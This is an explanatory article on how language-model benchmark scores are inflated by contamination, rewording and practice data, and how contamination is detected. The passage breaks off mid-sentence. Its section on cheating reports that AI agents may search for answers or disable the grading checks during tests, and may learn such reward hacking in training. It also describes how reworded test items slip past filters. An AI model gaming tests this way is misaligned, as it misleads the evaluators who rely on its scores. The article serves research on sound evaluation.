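# How language-model benchmarks are gamed and corrupted, and how to design them to resist it

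## How a benchmark turns answers into a ranking, and where that can go wrong

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, like the ones behind ChatGPT. A language-model benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. An evaluator runs the model on the tasks, and a grader scores the answers. The result is a percentage or a place on a leaderboard, a public ranking of models. Researchers use these results to choose between methods, companies quote them to shareholders, and government testers use them to judge, for example, how much a model might help someone attack computer systems.

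Benchmarks influenced the direction of AI research long before chatbots existed. Quanta Magazine recounts in *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) that a 1987 speech benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that the most advanced AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods. This helped cause a long slump in funding. In 2012 a neural network won by a wide margin on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs, and funding and talented researchers returned to the field.

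A score can also rise without any gain in the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. This is gaming in a broad sense, which includes accidents as well as deliberate tricks. Following two questions from when they are written to when they count toward the leaderboard shows where gaming can occur.

### From a question to a rank

Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. An invented multiple-choice item might be: "A sealed, rigid container holds gas at 300 kelvin. Someone heats it to 600 kelvin. What happens to the pressure? (A) It halves. (B) It stays the same. (C) It doubles. (D) It quadruples." The reference answer is C. An invented open-ended item might be: "Explain to a patient, in fewer than 150 words, why antibiotics will not cure a cold." Many different answers would be good, so the author writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points. The rubric for this item gives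 one point each for stating that viruses cause colds, stating that antibiotics act on bacteria, using plain language, and advising the patient what to do instead.

The authors then usually publish the items, often with the answers, so that other people can check and reuse them. Developers of language models collect text from the web, so they can collect the answers too.

An evaluator runs the test with a harness, the software that presents items to the model, sets its tools and limits, and collects its output. Someone has to decide how to word the prompt, how long the model may reason, whether it may search the web and how many attempts it gets. These choices affect the score. A model that solves a task in 30% of independent attempts will pass it 83% of the time if one success in five attempts earns credit. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network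 for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, therefore advises evaluators to record all such settings. It accepts that evaluators may adjust prompts to bring out what a particular model can do, but only using items separate from those behind the reported score. It counts failure to keep the two sets apart among the most common and consequential mistakes.

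A program can grade the gas question by finding the letter in the model's output and comparing it with C, a method known as exact matching. But a model that writes "the pressure doubles" and omits the letter may get no credit, in which case the benchmark has measured whether the model follows a format. A person could apply the rubric to the question about colds, but grading thousands of answers this way is expensive. Evaluators therefore often use an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the answers and has weaknesses of its own.

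The evaluator then averages the item scores within each task, combines the tasks and sorts the models. The method of combining tasks can change which model ranks first, even when the answers stay the same. Suppose model A scores 95, 70 and 70 on three tasks, and model B scores 75, 72 and 72. If the evaluator averages the task scores, A leads with 78.3 against 73. If the evaluator instead counts the tasks on which each model beats the other, B leads by two to one.

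### Why the items must be new to the model

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its output fits some body of data. A language model first goes through pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it copied from the web. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards some of the results, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely.

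If a model encountered the gas question with its answer, C, during any of this training, it can answer correctly without knowing any physics. The question is meant to represent all the questions that someone who understands gases could answer, such as ones about tyres or gas at 450 kelvin. A correct answer is evidence of that wider ability only if the model could not simply recall it.

Machine learning's standard remedy is to split the data into training and test sets, which *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) treats as the founding idea of traditional benchmarking. The researcher trains a model from scratch on one portion and scores it on the portion held out. If the *n* test items are a random draw from a larger pool, and the model had no access to them, the share *p* that it gets right estimates its success rate on the whole pool, with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).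 MMLU, a well-known benchmark, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions, so the standard error for a model that gets 80% of them right is about a third of a percentage point.

The formula accounts only for chance in which items were drawn. If the model has seen the answers, more items of the same kind will not help. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a language model has seen them, because many developers don't publish their training data. One response is to go back to withholding the items. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a voluntary programme that tests models on blind data, beginning with image analysis, as Defense One reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026).

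### What a score is evidence of

A benchmark needs items the model has not seen, but these alone do not settle what it measures. Psychologists faced this problem with personality and intelligence, which cannot be measured directly, and language-model researchers have borrowed their term "construct validity", the degree to which a score measures the ability that people take it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is exact matching. The link between phenomenon and task can fail, and so can the link between task and metric. If options A, B and D in the gas question were absurd, a model could choose C by elimination. An answer about colds could collect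 every point on the rubric and still leave a patient confused.

One way to check whether a benchmark measures the ability it claims to measure is to compare its scores with those from other benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two requirements that go back to work by Cronbach and Meehl in 1955. Scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning, for example, should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). Of the 445 benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity.

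Broader claims about a model's ability are harder to support with a benchmark score. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022) objects to treating any finite collection of tasks as a measure of "general" ability, since every collection is specific to the data and setting it came from. The paper rejects the inference from a good score on some tasks to competence at everything, but doesn't deny that benchmarks are useful.

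### Goodhart's law and the case for benchmarks

Once a high score brings customers or prestige, people work to raise it. The consequence is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed it in 1975. Kirk's *Benchmarks are bad* gives the common wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure."

Taken literally, that claim is too strong. Kirk, writing about computer hardware benchmarks, grants that some tuning improves real performance and some improves only the benchmark score. A developer who wants a better score on the gas question can teach the model physics or teach it to answer C, and the damage depends on which is easier and whether anyone can tell the difference. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly argues that the pressure makes measurement unstable but not useless.

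The fullest defence of benchmarks comes from Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany and the author of *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). In an essay of the same title for the institute, he lists the complaints about gaming, bias and poor transfer to the real world, and agrees that "all of this is true". He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians recommended keeping test sets locked away, but machine-learning researchers put them on the internet. Yet ImageNet supported real improvements for nearly a decade under fierce competition.

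His explanation is that the lasting product of a benchmark is the ranking, which can be correct even when the scores are not. Suppose each model's score is *a* + *b*, where *a* reflects skill and *b* is whatever the model gains from features peculiar to this test. If *b* is the same for every model, all the scores are too high but the order is still correct. Two models are ranked in the wrong order only when the less skilled one's advantage in *b* is larger than its deficit in *a*.

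Image classification fits this description well. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could make it, with different categories and noisy labels taken from the web, and trained nine well-known model designs on it from scratch. Accuracies ran from roughly 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in the same order on both datasets.

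This result does not transfer directly to language models, because Salaudeen and Hardt gave every design the same training data, whereas each language-model developer assembles its own, so *b* can differ widely from model to model. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) found contradictory rankings even among benchmarks for similar skills. In a post about the work, Zhang (2026) puts the average agreement across 61 models and 24 benchmarks at 0.52 on Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Ties aside, two benchmarks with that level of agreement put about one pair of models in four in opposite order. To even out the models' preparation, the group fine-tunes every model on the same task-specific data before the test.

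Hardt's argument therefore holds best for the period he draws it from. It is also about how models compare with each other. Someone who needs to know whether a model can do a dangerous task at all, or is reliable enough for a hospital, needs its absolute level of performance, which does not carry over from one dataset to the next.

### Accident, manipulation and exploitation

A model's score on the physics benchmark can jump by ten points without any improvement in its physics, even if nobody did anything wrong. A student might post the gas question on a forum and get the answer in a reply, and the developer's software might then copy the page into the training data along with billions of others. Contamination is information about test items that reaches a model through its training. In *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, Chen, Chen and colleagues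 (2025) define contamination as inadvertent and regard the risk as unavoidable for benchmarks on the open web.

The developer may also have put the item in the training data on purpose. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calls this benchmark-specific training, and reserves "gaming" for strategic actions like this that aim to raise a particular model's leaderboard rank. The motive is commercial, since customers care about rank. Intent is hard to prove because the training data is secret.

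Many practices fall between accident and manipulation. For example, a developer who knows that a benchmark will contain multiple-choice physics questions can train a model on thousands of similar questions without using the test set. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, do not consider this malpractice, but it still distorts comparisons because a model with more practice can score higher than a better one.

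The remaining possibility is that the model itself exploited the test while taking it. A model with web access can search for the gas question and copy the answer, which makes it an acquired answer even though training played no part. A model that can run code may be able to disable the checks that grade its work. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, counts both as cheating, which it defines as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how evaluators have implemented it. The model need not have meant to deceive. In NIST's account, the measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, and whether the model understood that intent is a separate question. Models may learn to cheat this way through reinforcement learning, where exploiting a loophole in a training task can earn the same reward as honest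 work.

All of these produce the same ten points, so you can't tell them apart from the score alone, but their remedies differ. A marker in the benchmark files helps a careful developer filter them out of the training data, but it doesn't stop a developer who wants to include them. Cutting off web access prevents the model from searching for answers, but it can still recall any it has memorised.

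| Stage | Weakness | Who can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing items | Cues give the answer away; reference answers contain errors; items miss the intended skill | Developers and models; authors with a stake in the result |
| Publishing | Questions and answers spread across the web | Developers; models with web access |
| Training the model | Test items, or close relatives of them, enter the training data | Developers, though often nobody intends it |
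| Running the harness | Prompts, attempts and tools differ between models; the test environment exposes answers | Evaluators and developers who choose the settings; the model itself |
| Grading | Exact matching misreads formats; LLM judges have biases; grading code is open to tampering | Developers who tune answers to the grader; the model itself |
| Averaging | The choice of tasks and of averaging rule can decide the winner | Leaderboard operators; developers who train for selected tasks |
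| Ranking and reporting | Only the best of many versions or runs appears in public | Developers; voters, where votes set the rank |

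## How test data reaches training and what it does to scores

Most language-model developers try to keep test items out of their training data, usually with software that searches for matching text. For GPT-3, OpenAI counted any run of 13 matching words as contamination, and for GPT-4 it looked for 50 matching characters. Test items regularly get past such filters. Some get through word for word because of a mistake, but many have been reworded, translated or rewritten by another language model, which leaves little or no matching text.

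### Routes into the training data

The most familiar route is the web crawl, which picks up test items that people have posted online. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates from two developers. Meta found that more than 10% of MMLU test items were highly contaminated for Llama 2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-4's training data was contaminated with 25% of HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems.

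In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. One of its reinforcement-learning datasets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic scores and has since fixed the error.

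Reworded items are harder to find. In one GSM8K item, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day and she eats three for breakfast. Yang and colleagues reworded it so that the ducks "produce" the eggs and Janet "consumes" three for her morning meal. The arithmetic is identical, but a search for ten matching words finds nothing. To look for reworded items in real training data, they retrieved the training examples closest in meaning to each test item, then asked GPT-4 whether any was a rewording. In a sample of The Stack, a large collection of public code, they found versions of 31 of HumanEval's 164 problems.

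Benchmark authors sometimes create the overlap themselves. The test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, includes the question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?", and its official training set includes "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" The search found 79 such cases.

Test data can also reach training through synthetic data, which is training text written by a language model. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming examples generated by an OpenAI model, contains reworded versions of 21 HumanEval problems. One asks for a function that adds the numbers from 1 to *n*. That exercise is so common that the model may have produced it without having seen HumanEval, but a developer who trains on CodeAlpaca gets the overlap either way. Some developers also generate training data from benchmarks on purpose, by rewording a benchmark's training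 questions. This is widely accepted, as long as they don't reword the test questions instead.

Items can also reach a developer without appearing on the web. To test a commercial model, a researcher has to send the questions to the company that runs it. A researcher who asks the model to grade answers may send the reference answers too. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu and colleagues (2024) reviewed published work on ChatGPT and GPT-4 and found that researchers had exposed items from hundreds of benchmarks in this way, under terms that allowed OpenAI to train on them. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did so.

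### A test set labelled "train"

A contamination accident in July 2026 is unusually well documented. A German research consortium released Soofi S, an open model for German and English with 31.6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Its reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was 9.6 points higher than that of an Nvidia model with the same architecture, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). The consortium had also published the training data, and outsiders who examined it found reworded GPQA questions in English and in German translation.

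The developers explain the cause in their revised technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026). They had built a dataset of practice questions, QA-base, by rewording the training portions of 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training portion, but all of its questions are stored in a single block on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, under the site's default label, "train". The consortium's software selected questions by label, so it included GPQA's test questions. The same happened with three other benchmarks, on which the consortium had not reported scores.

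The leak wasn't apparent from the scores. GPQA-Diamond rose from 32.3 to 43.4 during the phase of training that included the leaked questions, but HumanEval rose by 18.3 points in the same phase and the science and technology part of MMLU by 9.0. The GPQA score also climbed gradually, with no jump when the leaked questions came in. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data for that phase. Nobody trained the same model without the leaked questions, so we can't tell how much of the 11.1-point rise came from them.

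The consortium withdrew its GPQA results, recalculated the averages for all 16 models in its comparison and released a cleaned dataset. Droste and colleagues say that the rankings elsewhere in the report did not change. They now check each benchmark's portions against its original publication, which would have prevented this accident. They also screen the training data for matching text, but this probably would have missed the GPQA questions because their own software had reworded them. The released model, Soofi S, still retains what it learned from those questions, so others who test it on GPQA may get scores that are too high.

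A project member told The Decoder that the episode shows openness works, since the community couldn't have found the problem if the data hadn't been public. That seems right, and it also means a developer that keeps its data secret could make the same mistake without outsiders finding out.

### How far reworded items can raise a score

Yang and colleagues measured an extreme case. They had a strong language model reword each item of a test set until a text-matching filter no longer flagged it. They trained small models on the reworded items, with 16 passes through the MMLU set, and tested them on the originals. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. CodeLlama, a programming model of the same size, rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0%. These far smaller models matched GPT-4, the leading model at the time,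 on all three benchmarks.

Training on translated test data also raised scores, so the models had learned more than the exact wording. Llama 2 still reached 80.9% on MMLU after training on the questions and options in Chinese. Training on HumanEval solutions translated into C produced a smaller gain, to 48.2%, but training on solutions in five programming languages raised CodeLlama's score to 67.1%.

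These figures are close to the most that leaked test data can raise a score, because the models trained on almost nothing but the test, whereas an accidental leak is a tiny part of an enormous collection. The comparison is also slightly uneven, since the original Llama models had five worked examples in the prompt and the retrained ones had none. Still, the experiment shows that a developer who wanted to cheat could have got a top score at little expense, and that the usual filter would have missed it. In a trial on pairs of original and reworded items from three MMLU subjects, a search for ten matching words caught none of the reworded ones.

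### Leaked fixes in SWE-bench Verified

Accidental contamination also affects commercial models, and the most detailed public evidence concerns a programming benchmark. SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a real bug report or feature request that the project's programmers have since resolved. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. The grader then runs hidden tests, including those that came with the human fix. In 2024 OpenAI had expert engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and released 500 that seemed clear and fair as SWE-bench Verified. For the next year and a half, developers routinely quoted their scores on it when they released models.

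By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the top score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models or flaws in the benchmark. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts.

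They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation and rejected other correct ones. For example, the tests for one task from the code-checking tool Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that wasn't in the description. One description mentions a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests check for all three faults that the human fix dealt with. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

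The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, so it can't be extended to all 500. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no honest solution could pass any of them, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best result at the time. This is a rough figure, because a lucky guess may solve some of the flawed tasks.

Leaked knowledge matters most on these tasks. A model that has memorized the original fix can supply the function name the tests require, while a better programmer who hasn't seen it could write a sound fix and fail. OpenAI noticed this when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, from the website-building toolkit Django, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter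 around version 4.1, which it had evidently learned from material about the release.

To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 could see the answers and had up to 15 turns with each model to draw out details. Other models judged how much task-specific information each model produced and whether GPT-5 had revealed too much, and people checked the strongest cases. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one task. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and the method for another and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, recited details of both the description and the fix.

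This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the material. It can't be used to compare them, because OpenAI published examples rather than a count of recalled tasks for each model. It also doesn't show that anyone trained on SWE-bench itself. The fixes are in the public history of popular software, so a developer who collects public code will collect them even after deleting every copy of the benchmark.

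OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory.

### When later training washes out the leak

Language models forget, so a leaked test item that appears a few times early in training may have little influence by the end. Bordt and colleagues tested this in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* by inserting benchmark questions into the training data of small models a controlled number of times. More repetitions raised scores further, but the advantage shrank as the models trained on more fresh text, and with enough of it, even many repetitions stopped making a difference. Since developers now train on far more text than they did a few years ago, finding a test item in a web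 crawl is weak evidence that the score is wrong.

This is less reassuring when the exposure happens late in training. The reworded GPQA questions entered Soofi S in the second of three phases, which its developers reserve for their best data, and the third phase was short. The ZebraLogic puzzles were in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, which is used near the end of training. Neither model had much training left in which it could forget the test questions.

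Another difficulty is that researchers keep the models small, because each level of exposure needs its own model trained from scratch. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of copies of the MATH test set in the training data, but its largest model had 344 million parameters, about a ninetieth of the size of Soofi S. Larger models generally memorise more from each exposure, so exposure that a small model forgets could still matter for a large one.

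### What a secret test set does not prevent

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that keeping test items secret deals with only one of five kinds of contamination. They classify each kind by the remedy that fails against it, so that someone publishing a score can work out which threats remain. Earlier classifications sort cases by how severe the exposure is or how it might be detected.

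Direct contamination means that the test item itself was in the training data, whether verbatim, reworded or translated. Contamination counts as direct if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it. The GPQA questions in Soofi S are an example, because they were public and nobody could have reworded them if they had been kept private.

A hospital might write a private test about rare genetic diseases, using published case reports. Even if the questions never leak, the case reports are on the web, so a model can recall the link between a set of symptoms and a gene without working anything out. Angulo and colleagues call this derivative contamination. It is especially hard to avoid in medicine, law and computer security, where the evidence for a correct answer is usually public before anyone writes the question. Test writers can reduce the problem by tracking where their material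 came from, or by writing questions that require combining several sources.

Checking the sources does not help if the model has already learned the outcome. For example, a question might present the evidence available in some earlier year and ask which gene causes a disease. If researchers have since identified the gene, and the model's training data runs past that discovery, the model can recall the answer instead of predicting it. Benchmark designers can avoid this problem, called temporal contamination, by asking about things that were still unresolved when the training data ended.

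New questions can still follow an old pattern. Angulo and colleagues point to models that do well on newly written word problems but often fail when someone changes the names or numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. This is distributional contamination: the model has trained on so many problems with the same pattern that it can answer without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing a set of harmless alterations before scoring and reporting how much they change the score.

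The fifth kind is acquired contamination, in which the model finds the answer during the test, so controlling the training data cannot prevent it.

The order helps show why one precaution often isn't enough. In practice, the categories can overlap. SWE-bench Verified fits two of them, since its tasks are public and the fixes would be public anyway. Angulo and colleagues have not yet tested their scheme on a broad set of documented contamination cases, which they describe as their next step. Distributional contamination is the most debatable category, because students also learn mathematics by learning the patterns of problems. Whether it makes a score misleading depends on what the score is supposed to show.

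### New items and near-duplicates

A direct way to check for inflated scores is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one. GSM1k does this for GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. People wrote new problems of the same kind and difficulty for GSM1k, and these were not published, so no model could have trained on them. A model that has learned school arithmetic should do equally well on both sets. A lower score on GSM1k suggests that part of the GSM8K score came from familiarity with that benchmark.

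*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that some families of models did consistently worse on the new problems, while the leading commercial models of the time showed little or no drop. Most models, including those with a gap, could still solve many problems they had never seen. If the new problems were slightly harder, they would produce a gap even without contamination, but the leading models' nearly equal scores make that an unlikely explanation for the larger gaps.

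Verbatim recall of the test can explain only part of the gaps. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K problems tended to have larger gaps, but the link was weak. Some models with clear signs of memorisation lost little on the new problems, and others lost a good deal without such signs.

Near-duplicates may be another part. Yang and colleagues found GSM8K training and test problems that differ only in names and numbers. In one pair, a person of a given age will be half as old as one relative and twice as old as another on a later birthday, and the model must add the relatives' present ages. A model trained on the training problem has seen the method for the test problem but not its text or answer. Yang and colleagues left open whether this should count as contamination.

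Spiesberger and colleagues measured how common such cases are and what effect they have. They count a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item, however different the two look. They call training on such examples soft contamination. They searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pre-training data and all of its later training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. A program picked out the passages closest in meaning to each test item, and a language model judged whether they were duplicates. The researchers found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of a set of competition problems from the website Codeforces. None of the filters that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Olmo team have described would have caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

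The finding for MBPP is less alarming than it sounds, because a match can be ordinary code. One MBPP item asks for a function that flattens nested lists, and the matching passage in Olmo 3's data is such a function. Programmers write these all the time, so a model would normally see some in training, and it would be strange to demand that a developer remove them. The more important question is whether training on duplicates makes a model better at the skill or only at the benchmark.

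Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and tested it on both. The clearest result came from MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories such as murder mysteries. The model's accuracy on the half it had not trained on rose from 66.0% to between 86% and 88%, about as high as on the other half. Exact copies and new stories built on the same structure had similar effects, while passages that covered similar topics but were not duplicates had almost no effect. Training on the duplicates did not change accuracy on TrueDetective, a different benchmark of detective stories. The researchers use the term shallow generalisation for cases where a model improves on unseen items from the same benchmark but not on a related one.

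The other two benchmarks do not fit as well. On ZebraLogic, reworded duplicates barely helped, and one heavily altered version lowered accuracy from 36.9% to about 28%. On MBPP, duplicates of one half raised accuracy on the other by 7.2 points, but they also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the gain looks like ordinary learning. The group acknowledges that the MuSR result has a weakness too. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where random guessing would get about 24%, so the stories may have been too hard for any improvement to show. The training examples also included worked reasoning from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so some of the gain may have come from learning how to approach such stories.

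A further experiment used a more realistic share of duplicates. From the MBPP search, the group estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They mixed duplicates of 125 MuSR items into ordinary training data at that rate for each item, or 500 duplicates among 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on items not duplicated in training than the same models trained without any duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the version trained without duplicates got worse during training.

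However, the rate comes from beginners' programming exercises, and the search found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. The experiment therefore shows what would happen if a reasoning benchmark had as many near-copies in circulation as a simple Python exercise does. That could become more common, because developers increasingly generate reworded training data in bulk.

Spiesberger and colleagues also consider a more basic objection, that a model which generalises poorly beyond its training data may still be useful if developers can include every common task in that data. They accept this but want developers to be open about doing it. Poor generalisation matters mainly to people who use the score to predict how a model will handle unfamiliar problems, and much less to users whose tasks resemble the benchmark.

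### Practice without a leak

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much training on the test task, meaning practice on similar questions without any leaked items, distorts comparisons between models. On MMLU and GSM8K, newer models outscored older ones that had used the same amount of computing power. When the researchers fine-tuned all of the models on the same practice questions before testing them, most of that advantage disappeared. Much of the apparent progress in how developers build models came from newer models having had more practice with the format and the type of problem.

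With the same adjustment, abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly at a certain model size emerged more gradually. Without practice on the task, small models often score no better than chance on multiple-choice tests, and larger ones then improve quickly. With practice, smaller models also scored above chance, apparently because some of them had been failing at the test's format.

Even apart from the leaked GPQA questions, Soofi S was trained on practice material of this kind. QA-base was supposed to contain practice questions for 25 benchmarks, and it worked as its developers intended for 21 of them. Droste and colleagues disclose this and note that the developers of Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 used similar material. Their harness gave all 16 models identical prompts and settings, but it could not equalize how much practice material each model had been trained on.

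## Testing whether a model has seen the test

Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, so researchers have developed ways to test the model itself for contamination. An auditor might claim that a model saw the gas question, meaning it was in the training data. A stronger claim is that the model memorised the question and can recite it or its answer. For leaderboard readers, the most important claim is that the score is inflated, meaning the model would do worse on new questions of the same kind.

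One of these claims can be true while another is false. A model that saw a question once may have forgotten it by the end of training. A model that can recite a question may also be able to solve it unaided, in which case memorising it adds nothing to the score. And a model trained on thousands of similar questions can have an inflated score without having seen any of the test.

The claims an auditor can check depend on the auditor's access. A developer can search the training data, and anyone who runs an open model can read the probabilities it assigns to a text, but users of a commercial model often see only its answers.

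### Searching the training data

Developers usually search for n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words, that appear in both the test and the training data. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways of counting them. For GPT-2, OpenAI reported that an average of 3.2% of a test set's eight-word runs also occurred in the training data. For PaLM, Google flagged a test item if at least 70% of its eight-word runs occurred in the training data. For Llama 2, Meta counted tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It marked a token as contaminated if it belonged to a match of more than ten tokens, and allowed the test and training passages to differ in up to four places. Two developers could therefore report different levels of contamination for the same data.

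Matching on short runs of words causes false alarms. A reading test that quotes Wikipedia will match any training set that includes Wikipedia, even if the questions and answers aren't there. Matching on longer runs misses more copies, because one changed word breaks every run that contains it. If someone replaces every eighth word of a question, no eight-word run will match, although a reader would recognise the question at once. A full paraphrase changes far more words than that, so this method will usually miss it too.

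Developers can also compare meanings. A program converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The Open-Platypus dataset excludes items whose similarity to a test question exceeded 80%. Any such cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues had a language model make the final decision.

A match shows that the text was in the training data. To find out whether it affected the score, developers often compare results on the flagged and unflagged items, and for GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4 they found little difference. But this comparison can understate the effect, because training on some test items can also raise scores on the others. In *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy*, Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on general instructions mixed with half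 the items from each of four benchmarks. After one pass through this data, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 76.6% on the half it had trained on, compared with 55.1% for the same model without the test items. On the half it had not trained on, it scored 63.6%, compared with 53.8%.

Outsiders can rarely run such a search. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) reports that none of the top ten models on one leaderboard had disclosed its training data.

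### The least likely words

A language model assigns a probability to each token, given the text before it. Training raises the probability of the training text, so an unusually high probability for a passage may be a sign that the model has seen it. However, simple or conventional text also gets a high probability.

A method called Min-K% Prob tries to get around this by looking only at the tokens the model finds hardest to predict. In "A sealed, rigid container holds gas at 300 kelvin", the word "at" is easy to guess, but "rigid" and "300" are not. If even those have fairly high probabilities, the model may have met the sentence before. For a text *x*, the score is

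Min-K%(*x*) = (1/|*E*|) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁),

where *E* is the set of the *k*% least likely tokens and the sum runs over the tokens in *E*. A typical choice for *k* is 20. The closer the score is to zero, the more likely it is that the model has seen the text.

Fu and colleagues tested this on open models, using up to 1,000 passages from the training data and 1,000 similar passages that the developers had held out. They used the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen seen passage gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. In the examples they report for pre-training data, Min-K% scored between 48.5% and 54.0%. It did better on some fine-tuning data, reaching 93.4% on one medical dataset, where a simpler measure based on the first 200 tokens reached 99.4%. On another medical dataset from the same model's training, Min-K% was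 again close to guessing.

Earlier tests gave better results partly because the seen and unseen texts differed in other ways. The original Min-K% study compared Wikipedia articles about events before and after a model's release, so a detector could succeed by recognizing newer topics. When Fu and colleagues took the seen and unseen passages from different fields, the AUC depended mostly on which field was easier to predict.

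Their review covers 50 papers and identifies eight assumptions behind the detection methods, such as the assumption that models give seen text a higher probability. Six can fail, and the other two have requirements that make them hard to test. Min-K% also has no natural cut-off. Setting one requires similar text that the model definitely hasn't seen, which is often unavailable for a popular benchmark.

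### Whether the model prefers the published order

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) avoids that problem by comparing a benchmark with reordered copies of itself. The items in a benchmark file usually come in an arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than other orders, but a model that trained on the file may have learned which item follows which.

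The auditor joins the items into one long text in their published order and records the probability that the model assigns to it. The auditor then shuffles the items many times, records the probability of each shuffled version, and calculates

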